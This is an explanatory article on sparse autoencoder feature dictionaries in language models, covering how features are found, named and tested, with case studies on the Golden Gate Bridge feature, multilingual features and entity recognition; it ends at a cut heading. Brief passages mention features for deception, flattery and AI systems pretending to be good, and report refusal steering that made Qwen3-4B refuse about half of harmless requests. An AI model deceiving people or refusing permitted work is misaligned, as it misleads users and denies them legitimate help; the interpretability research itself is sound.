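# Interpretable features found in the dictionaries of large language models

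## What a feature dictionary is and how its entries are found, named and tested

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in a language model's internal activity. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally represents one concept that a person would recognise, such as a city, a programming error or a mood. A small separate neural network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns the list from samples of the model's activity, without anyone specifying the concepts beforehand.

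The method drew wide attention in May 2024, when the AI company Anthropic published three dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described entries for famous people and places, bugs in code, flattery, deception and much else, and showed that turning an entry up or down could change what the model wrote. The paper also warned against reading too much into the existence of such entries, since a model can represent lying without lying. Researchers have to test whether a feature's name is accurate, and the tests rely on a few technical ideas.

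### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token passes through the layers as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its numbers at a given layer are called activations. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers.

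The individual neurons of a language model are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and explain them with two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis is that a model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions.

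A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a concept represented along one changes a reading of the other by less than 2% of the concept's strength. This interference usually stays small because a given token involves only a few of the concepts that the model can represent. If thousands were present at once, the interference would add up to noise.

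Small artificial networks show superposition, but the theory is less certain for large models. Templeton and colleagues find it useful in practice but concede that it has had little testing. They also think it plausible that some concepts occupy a surface of several dimensions instead of a single direction.

### From one activation to a few features

If a model does store concepts this way, a standard technique can look for them. Dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions such that every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of just a few. The SAE is a cheap approximation to it, with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector into one strength per feature:

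$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here **x** is the activation vector of one token, with D numbers, which Templeton and colleagues first rescale so that its squared length averages D. The row of weights W<sup>enc</sup><sub>i</sub> and the single number b<sup>enc</sup><sub>i</sub>, the bias, belong to feature i. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves most features off. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the strengths:

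$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

F is the number of features, **c** is a constant offset, and **d**<sub>i</sub>, one column of the decoder's weights, is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\;\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_1\rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_F\rVert\big]\Big)$$

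The average is over the training tokens, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to feature strength, with λ setting the rate. Without the column length in that term, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. The paper defines a feature's activation as the product of its strength and column length.

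An invented example illustrates the two terms. Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers and the dictionary eight entries, every decoder column has length 1, and the offset is zero. The token is "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", and its activation vector is (3.1, 4.5, 2.0, 1.0). The encoder row of the first feature is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) with a bias of −0.46, which gives 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.46 = 5. Two other features are also above zero, and the remaining five are not.

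| Feature | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| the word "bridge" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 2.0, 0) |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | (3.0, 4.6, 2.0, 0.8) |

The squared error between the sum and the true vector is 0.06, and the three activations add up to 8, so the loss on this token is 0.06 + 8λ. Dropping the San Francisco feature would raise the error to 1.26 and lower the penalty to 7λ, so keeping it gives a lower loss as long as λ is below 1.2. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

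The L1 penalty increases with the strength of activations as well as their number, so the activations that survive are systematically too low. Later designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature, and its sparsity penalty depends on the number of active features rather than their strengths. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), whose dictionaries use JumpReLU, calls a dictionary entry a "latent" and reserves "feature" for the concept that the model itself is supposed to represent. The distinction is fair because training optimises only reconstruction and sparsity, in the hope that the resulting entries will be interpretable.

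### The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and their relatives

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the inside of a layer and so takes less compute to work with, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The sparsity coefficient λ was 5, which is meaningful only relative to how they scaled the activations. The training data resembled part of the model's pretraining data, but included no images and none of the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model.

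On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, which is fewer than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations (the differences between one token's vector and another's), so the features left up to 35% unexplained. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

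The paper gives features identifiers such as 34M/31164353, which is entry 31,164,353 of the dictionary with about 34 million features. The second number is only a position in the list, so 1M/3, a feature for transit infrastructure in the smallest dictionary, has no connection with entry 3 of another dictionary. The entries of different dictionaries also don't match one to one, because a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

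This line of work began with far smaller models, such as the single-layer transformer from which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Shu and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 and found, among others, a feature for the idea that humans have flaws, while Google DeepMind applied the method to its open Gemma 2 models. McDougall and colleagues extended the DeepMind work to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million features per dictionary. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The team also wrote, in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. In May 2026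 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, with TopK dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for all layers of seven Qwen models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues describe dictionaries that they trained concurrently on the chat-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models and planned to release in the following months. The open dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's largest, but outsiders can run experiments on them, which they cannot do on Claude 3 Sonnet.

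### How researchers find a feature

A dictionary with 34 million entries is too large to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly looked for a concept by taking a single prompt that involved it and checking which features were strongest on a particular token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

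Often, though, the strongest features on a prompt concern punctuation, syntax or particular words. Researchers therefore used several prompts at once, kept the features active on all of them, and discarded those also active on negative prompts, which lacked the concept. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for example stories of AI systems pretending to be good. *Qwen-Scope* describes a numerical version that takes a positive and a negative group of texts, averages each feature's activation within each group, and ranks the features by the difference. Texts from the two groups that differ only in the concept are called contrastive pairs.

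The same texts can also yield a direction without a dictionary. Subtracting the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones gives a simple linear probe, which can also steer a model. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts for which steering with a feature had worked. The probe steered the model about as well as the feature for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature gave useful results. The probes were at a disadvantage because each was built from only one or two positive and one or two negative examples, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that probes with more data might do as well as features or better.

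Researchers can find features by starting from an interesting one and looking at its neighbours, as measured by the cosine between decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues did this with an immunology feature, 1M/533737, and found nearby clusters for weakened immune systems, for particular diseases, and for vaccines and other techniques. They found a cluster for immunity in the legal and social sense farther away. This kind of search can turn up concepts that nobody thought to write a prompt for.

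A further method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. It takes two candidates for the next token, a and b, and the scores (logits) ℓ that the model assigns to them:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_a - \ell_b\right)$$

The gradient ∇ measures how the gap between the two scores changes when the activation vector shifts slightly. Multiplied by the feature's direction and strength, it estimates how much of the gap would vanish if the feature were switched off. Ablation measures this directly by setting the feature to zero at one token, running the rest of the model and comparing the outputs. Because ablation requires a separate run for each feature at each token, attribution often serves as a first filter.

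The features most active on a prompt can be very different from those that most influence the output. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the scores of "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, roughly as one would hope if the model works out the answer in steps. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation on the prompt, and the California feature 97th. Across this example and one other, the ablation effect had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation. Templeton and colleagues describe the Kobe Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same procedure found only features tied to the wording of the input or to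 the output.

### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, called its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues used The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text, and printed examples from each feature's top 20. They also sampled passages with lower activation, because the top examples show only the most extreme cases. The transit feature, 1M/3, responds strongly to passages about trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly to passages such as instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

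People cannot do this reading by hand for millions of features, but a language model can be given the passages on which a feature fires and asked to write a short description, called an automated label. These labels sped up every kind of search for Templeton and colleagues, who compare them to variable names in a program.

A feature can also be named by its effect on the model's output. Shu and colleagues describe a method that projects the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and lists the words it makes more likely. They cite findings that these lists predict the model's own text better than descriptions based on the input do. A name taken from top-activating examples describes what activates the feature, but not necessarily how it affects the output.

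### How researchers test a feature

Two quantities describe how well a name fits. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present given that the feature fires. Sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires given that the concept is present. (Elsewhere in machine learning the usual names are precision and recall.)

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare a feature's description with about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, and score each on this scale:

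- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole context.
- 1: it relates to the context only vaguely, or not near the highlighted words.
- 2: it fits the highlighted words loosely, or fits the text close to them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

They did this for four features with straightforward meanings, including the transit feature and one for the brain sciences, 34M/9493533. The scores were consistently high where activations were strong and fell as activations weakened. The drop may reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the concept is present, a faulty dictionary, or a slightly wrong name, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

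Sensitivity was harder to measure, and the paper reports no systematic measurement of it. Measuring it requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, which texts written to match the feature's name don't provide. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label suggests, in which case it will not activate on many texts that seem to fit.

The other half of the testing concerns behaviour. Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value. At every token, they split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one feature's value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. They expressed the chosen value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation over the training data. If the highest activation of the bridge feature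 in the invented example were 6, clamping it to ten times its maximum would raise it from 5 to 60 and move the vector from (3.1, 4.5, 2.0, 1.0) to (36.1, 48.5, 2.0, 1.0). A feature can also be clamped to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, and this pushes the model away from the concept. *Qwen-Scope* uses a simpler kind of steering that adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, regardless of the feature's current value.

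Interesting results usually required clamping a feature to values outside the range that occurs in ordinary text, mostly between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times, the model broke down and might repeat one token forever. Templeton and colleagues suspect that a single feature has to be exaggerated because related features normally fire together. A clamped model is in a state that ordinary text does not produce. Clamping can show that a direction can push the output towards a concept, but ablation is the better guide to what the feature contributes at its usual strength.

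Side effects need measuring as well. He and colleagues added the direction of a refusal feature to the residual stream of Qwen3-4B and measured refusals by counting stock refusal phrases in the answers. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the share of unsafe requests refused rose from 68.5% to 95%, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. Steering with a random feature instead lowered refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3%. Since even a random feature can change behaviour a great deal, a steering result means little without such a control.

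### Four questions for any named feature

1. Does the feature fire on the concept? Top-activating examples are the usual evidence. Scores across the whole range of activation are better, because a name can fit the strongest passages and fail on the rest.
2. Does changing the feature change the model's behaviour in the way the name suggests? It matters how far outside its normal range the feature had to go, and whether anyone tried a random direction for comparison.
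3. Does the feature detect the concept in new data? This is a question of sensitivity, asked of texts that played no part in finding or naming the feature. The natural rival is a linear probe trained on a decent number of labelled examples.
4. Did someone pick the feature by hand? Templeton and colleagues state that they chose their four scored features for clear meanings and not as a representative sample. A striking example proves that such features exist, but it leaves open how common they are among the millions of others.

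## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: one concept across languages and images

The most famous entry in any feature dictionary is 34M/31164353, which fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It makes a good first case because readers can nearly always tell whether a passage is about the bridge, whereas they may disagree about whether a passage contains deception or flattery.

### What the feature responds to

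Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature and three others for specificity, using Claude 3 Opus to score about 1,000 activations. The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge itself. Weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and other monuments and tourist attractions.

The weak activations may occur because the feature responds most to central examples of its concept and slightly to related ones. Interference may also produce a weak activation on, for example, a passage about Alcatraz. Templeton and colleagues found that setting the weakest activations of features to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, and they doubt that such activations mean much. If the feature is used as a detector, a strong activation is good evidence that the text mentions the bridge,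 while a weak one may only mean that the text mentions something related.

As a basic check of sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. On every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. These languages use different scripts, so the feature can't depend on one spelling of the name. But these opening sentences are an easy test because they give the bridge's name and location. The check doesn't show how often the feature fires on a passing mention, or on a description that never names the bridge.

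The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. This is probably because Claude 3 Sonnet turns images into vectors that pass through the same residual stream as text. If the model represents a photograph of the bridge along the same direction as written mentions, a dictionary that found this direction in text will also respond to the photograph. The other three features that Templeton and colleagues scored, including those for transit infrastructure and the brain sciences, fired on relevant images too.

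The evidence for images is thinner than the evidence for text. Templeton and colleagues curated the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, whereas they ranked and sampled the text examples from large public collections. The Claude 3 Opus scores covered only text. Hand-picked images can show that a feature carries over from text to images, but not how often the bridge feature fires on other red suspension bridges or what share of the dictionary responds to images at all. Templeton and colleagues see the result as a reason for optimism, because images are very unlike anything in the dictionary's training data, but they caution against reading too much into it.

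### Turning the feature up

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a fairly independent check of the feature's name, because the name came from texts that activate the feature, and the steering prompts did not activate it on their own.

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic turned this feature up in a version of the model and made that version available on its public website for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

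Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to role-play, added hidden instructions or trained it on new data, and called the intervention precise and surgical. That is a fair description of the change to the activations, which involved a single feature, but the effect on behaviour was much broader. The model mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions. Like other clamping experiments, the demonstration is little evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength, for example when someone asks how long the bridge is.

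### Neighbours and feature splitting

The features closest to the bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, are farther away. Features for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are farther still. Features that are closer together in the dictionary thus tend to be closer in meaning, although training did not explicitly require this.

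The neighbourhood also changes with the size of the dictionary. The dictionary with about 1 million entries has one San Francisco feature in this neighbourhood, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The loss function partly explains why larger dictionaries contain narrower features. Suppose a small dictionary has a San Francisco feature with direction (1, 0) and a prison feature with direction (0, 1), and the activation vector for a passage about Alcatraz is (3, 4). The two features reconstruct the vector exactly with activations of 3 and 4, so the L1 penalty is 7λ. A larger dictionary can add an Alcatraz feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), which reconstructs the same vector alone with an activation of 5 and reduces the penalty to 5λ. A penalty on the number of active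 features would also fall, because one feature replaces two. The loss therefore favours narrower features when the dictionary has spare entries and the combination is common enough.

Splitting makes it hard to say how many San Francisco concepts the model has. The count could be one, two or eleven depending on the dictionary, though the model is the same. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results might change if a dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts differently. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no apparent parent in the smaller ones. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature, but nothing in the same area of the smallest dictionary seems related to them.

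### Three claims about shared features

The bridge feature is one of many that Templeton and colleagues describe as multilingual. People often run together three different claims about such features:

- A feature fires on the same concept in many languages.
- The model computes with the shared feature, so changing it changes the answer in each language.
- Most of a model's features are shared between languages.

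The Wikipedia check supports only the claim about firing. A feature could respond reliably to a concept in every language without affecting what the model writes. A dictionary could also contain a few thousand shared features while each of its millions of other features responded to only one language.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammar is a harder test than a landmark, because languages mark plurals, gender and tense with unrelated words and endings. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied 23 languages in two open models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Aya-23-8B's developers built it for all 23 languages. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model. For each combination of language and grammatical concept, they trained a linear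 probe to predict the concept from the activations, then used attribution to list the 32 features that most influenced the probe.

The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. At 50%, two lists of 32 features share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so this kind of sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

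Ablating every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages cut the Llama probes' average performance to 61%, close to guessing. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. A small set of features therefore carries most of the grammatical information the probes use. But a probe is a separate classifier, and the model may not use the same information when it generates text.

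Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by clamping one feature per concept while Llama translated between English, French, German and, for number and tense, Turkish. Clamping a single feature often changed a translation from present to past tense or from singular to plural, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, clamping one feature often failed. On more natural sentences, the researchers had to tune the clamping strength for each concept and language, and some of the output was degenerate. Some features with a large effect on the probes also had no comparable effect on the model's writing.

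### Whether the model computes with shared features

Stronger evidence comes from a task simple enough to trace in full. Anthropic's interpretability team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the model arrives at a shared concept of largeness and then translates it into the language of the question.

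The team used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates how the model turns one layer's activations into those of later layers. The team grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were among the most influential features for all three, so the model reached the answer in similar but not identical ways across languages.

The team then suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" that it had found on an English prompt. In all three languages, the model now gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Features from an English sentence had changed a computation in French and Chinese, which observing them fire could not have shown. However, the answer changed only when the new features were about four times as active as on their original prompt, and the team set them to six times their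 original activity.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the task on Llama 3.1 8B without a dictionary. It identifies tens of neurons that encode the concept and hundreds that encode the language. The concept neurons are in the early and middle layers, while the language neurons are throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. Since neurons are part of the model itself, the split between concept and language is unlikely to be a side effect of training a dictionary.

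Work on grammatical number shows such a computation in more detail, though mostly in English. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examined how three models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They found many features for plural nouns but almost none for singular ones, as if the singular were the default. In Gemma-2-2b, on sentences such as "The dogs that the cat sees", they set the main plural feature to the value it has for a singular noun. This closed 56% of the gap between the model's verb preferences for plural and singular subjects. The opposite change, in the singular sentences, closed only 26%. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 46% and 69%, so there the change from singular to plural had the larger effect.

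In Pythia-70M, the smallest of the three models, the feature that most favours plural English verbs also favours Portuguese *são* and French *sont* ("they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have"). Solinsky and Pakhomov found this in the model's output weights. It shows that plural verbs in these languages share a direction, but the test sentences were all English, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses that direction to write correct French.

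### Features for the language itself

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a representation that all languages share in a model's inner layers, followed by language-specific decoding in later layers. Intervening on a small set of features was enough to change the output language.

Qian and Scherrer (2026) got a very different result with ordinary SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They collected passages that Gemma 3 4B translated well for one language pair, such as Hindi to English, but badly for another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual-stream vector at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, to find out what the vector contained at each depth.

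Around layer 16, the copied vector switched the output to English in 68% to 94% of cases. A vector from an unrelated passage worked equally well, so what it carried was a general signal for English. Content arrived one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, a vector from the same question in a language that the model handled better raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a vector from a different question left it at about chance. Languages other than English mostly emerged several layers after that. Two other models had the same order:

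| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

Qian and Scherrer then tried to cause the switch to English with features from the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. They chose three to seven features per layer and checked by hand that each related to the languages in question. Removing the old language's features and adding the English ones left 0% to 5% of outputs in English, no more than without any intervention. Copying the whole vector at the same layer had put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength made no difference. The likely reason is that the English signal was a single direction that the dictionary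 represented poorly. At layer 15, the 50 most relevant features together accounted for only 48% of it.

Closely related languages gave the reverse result. The 50 most relevant features accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction that separates Norwegian Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing them did not change the output language. This is weak evidence that the features don't affect the language, because even copying the entire vector switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases. The model may determine the output language at other tokens or over several layers.

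The failure with English is more informative, but it may not contradict the success with cross-layer transcoders, because Qian and Scherrer changed one vector at one layer, whereas a transcoder feature can write to many layers. They also note that another dictionary might represent the English signal better. For Llama, the available dictionary reconstructed the relevant vectors too poorly for them to run the test. Their experiment does show that a feature can fire reliably on a language without being an effective way to make the model write in it.

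### How much of a model is shared

To estimate the overall share, Anthropic's team took paragraphs on many topics, translated them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku fired anywhere in each version. The team then divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and they have 50 in common, the result is 50/150, or 33%, even though half of each version's features are shared.

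The overlap was low in the first and last layers, where the model processes particular words, and higher in the middle. It also grew with model size. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where one would therefore expect to find multilingual features. Their examples are unlikely to be representative of the first and last layers.

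Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to the measurement and found that the overlap between translations also rises with text length. This could happen simply because longer texts pick up more stray activations unrelated to meaning. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Both results fit the idea that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, though Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary.

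Whether most features are shared therefore depends on the layer, the model, the length of the text and the kind of feature. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that the low-level code features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which mark elements of syntax, showed some transfer from Python to related programming languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

Shared features are also not necessarily neutral between languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional language-specific features. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise think the shared grammatical concepts in a model trained mostly on English are probably biased towards English grammar.

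## Features for famous people and for whether the model knows a name

Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet contain features for places and for individual people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. Dictionaries of other models contain features for whether the model recognises a name, and these apply to basketball players, films and cities alike. Researchers have tested these recognition features more thoroughly because they might explain why a model sometimes makes up facts about a person instead of answering "I don't know".

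### People and countries

The person features fire on descriptions and historical context as well as on names. The top-activating examples for Thatcher include a memory of watching her enter Downing Street, and those for Earhart include an account of her disappearance while trying to circle the globe in 1937. Country features behave similarly. The Belgium feature, 34M/5381828, fires on passages about waffles, chocolate and the country's language divide, and the Iceland feature, 34M/32188099, on a passage about the oldest democracy in Northern Europe.

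Many of these passages also contain the name, often just before the description, so the feature may simply stay active after the name. A stricter test would use passages that describe the person or country without the name, but Templeton and colleagues don't report one for these features.

### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

A feature can fire on a person's name without affecting the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues used ablation to find features that do affect it, first on the sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played and then on one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which the model should complete with "Boston" (for the Boston Celtics). The five features with the largest effects on the first sentence all came from the smallest dictionary:

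| Feature | What it responds to | Effect on the rival question |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/391411 | Kobe Bryant | one of the two largest |
| 1M/81163 | California, most strongly on the text after the word | low |
| 1M/201767 | capitals | not reported |
| 1M/980087 | Los Angeles, including its phone numbers | low |
| 1M/447200 | the Los Angeles Lakers | one of the two largest |

The first sentence doesn't mention the Lakers, Los Angeles or California, so the model must have supplied these from what it had learned about Bryant. The California feature had little effect on the rival question, where the most important features after those for Bryant and the Lakers were for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. If the California feature mattered merely because Bryant is associated with California, it should have mattered for both questions.

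The result depended on the wrong answer used for comparison, even in this somewhat cherry-picked example. With an answer other than "Albany", the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. Templeton and colleagues suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city rather than finishing the sentence with a tautology. On prompts where the method found no intermediate steps, those steps may have happened before or after the one layer that the dictionary covers.

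Later work makes the example look less like a fluke. According to *ADAG* (2026), studies of Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B found that the models took very similar steps to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, first recalling the state and then its capital. However, researchers interpreted those results by hand, and this is one of the best-studied questions in the field, so it may be an unusually clear case.

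### Why strong activation is a poor guide to importance

The features that mattered most on the Bryant prompt were far from the most active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

The attribution formula also accounts for how much each unit of activation changes the gap between the two answers. If a punctuation feature has an activation of 20 but each unit widens the gap by only 0.01, its attribution is 0.2. If a Lakers feature has an activation of only 2 but each unit widens the gap by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6, three times as large.

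The correlations with ablation effects, 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation, come from this prompt and one about a man called John who wants to be alone. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in ablation effects that a linear relationship accounts for, about 66% for attribution and 1% for activation. Two prompts are too few to expect the same figures elsewhere, but the most active features mainly describe the text, and the formula gives no reason to expect activation alone to predict ablation effects well.

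### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as one naming a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. The unknown names were therefore mostly real but obscure, although the paper also illustrates its features with invented names.

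The researchers then recorded which features fired on the last token of each name. For each feature j, they calculated a separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_j = f^{\text{unknown}}_j - f^{\text{known}}_j$$

Here f is the share of names in each group on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 for players. If it scores 0.4 for songs and more than 0.4 for films and cities, its minimum score is 0.4. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature with the highest minimum score, to favor features that work for all four types over one that works only for players. They chose the known-entity feature the same way, but subtracted the share for unknown names from the share for known ones. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

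The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fires on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity feature fires on the made-up player Wilson Brown, film *20 Angry Men* and Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test the features on new names, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of songs on which it fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
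|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction in all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity feature misses almost half of the songs. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured the Gemma 2 2B features on 800 names from the original test set. Given a random pair of one known and one unknown name, the known-entity feature ranks them correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown-entity feature about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

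### Steering towards refusal or invention

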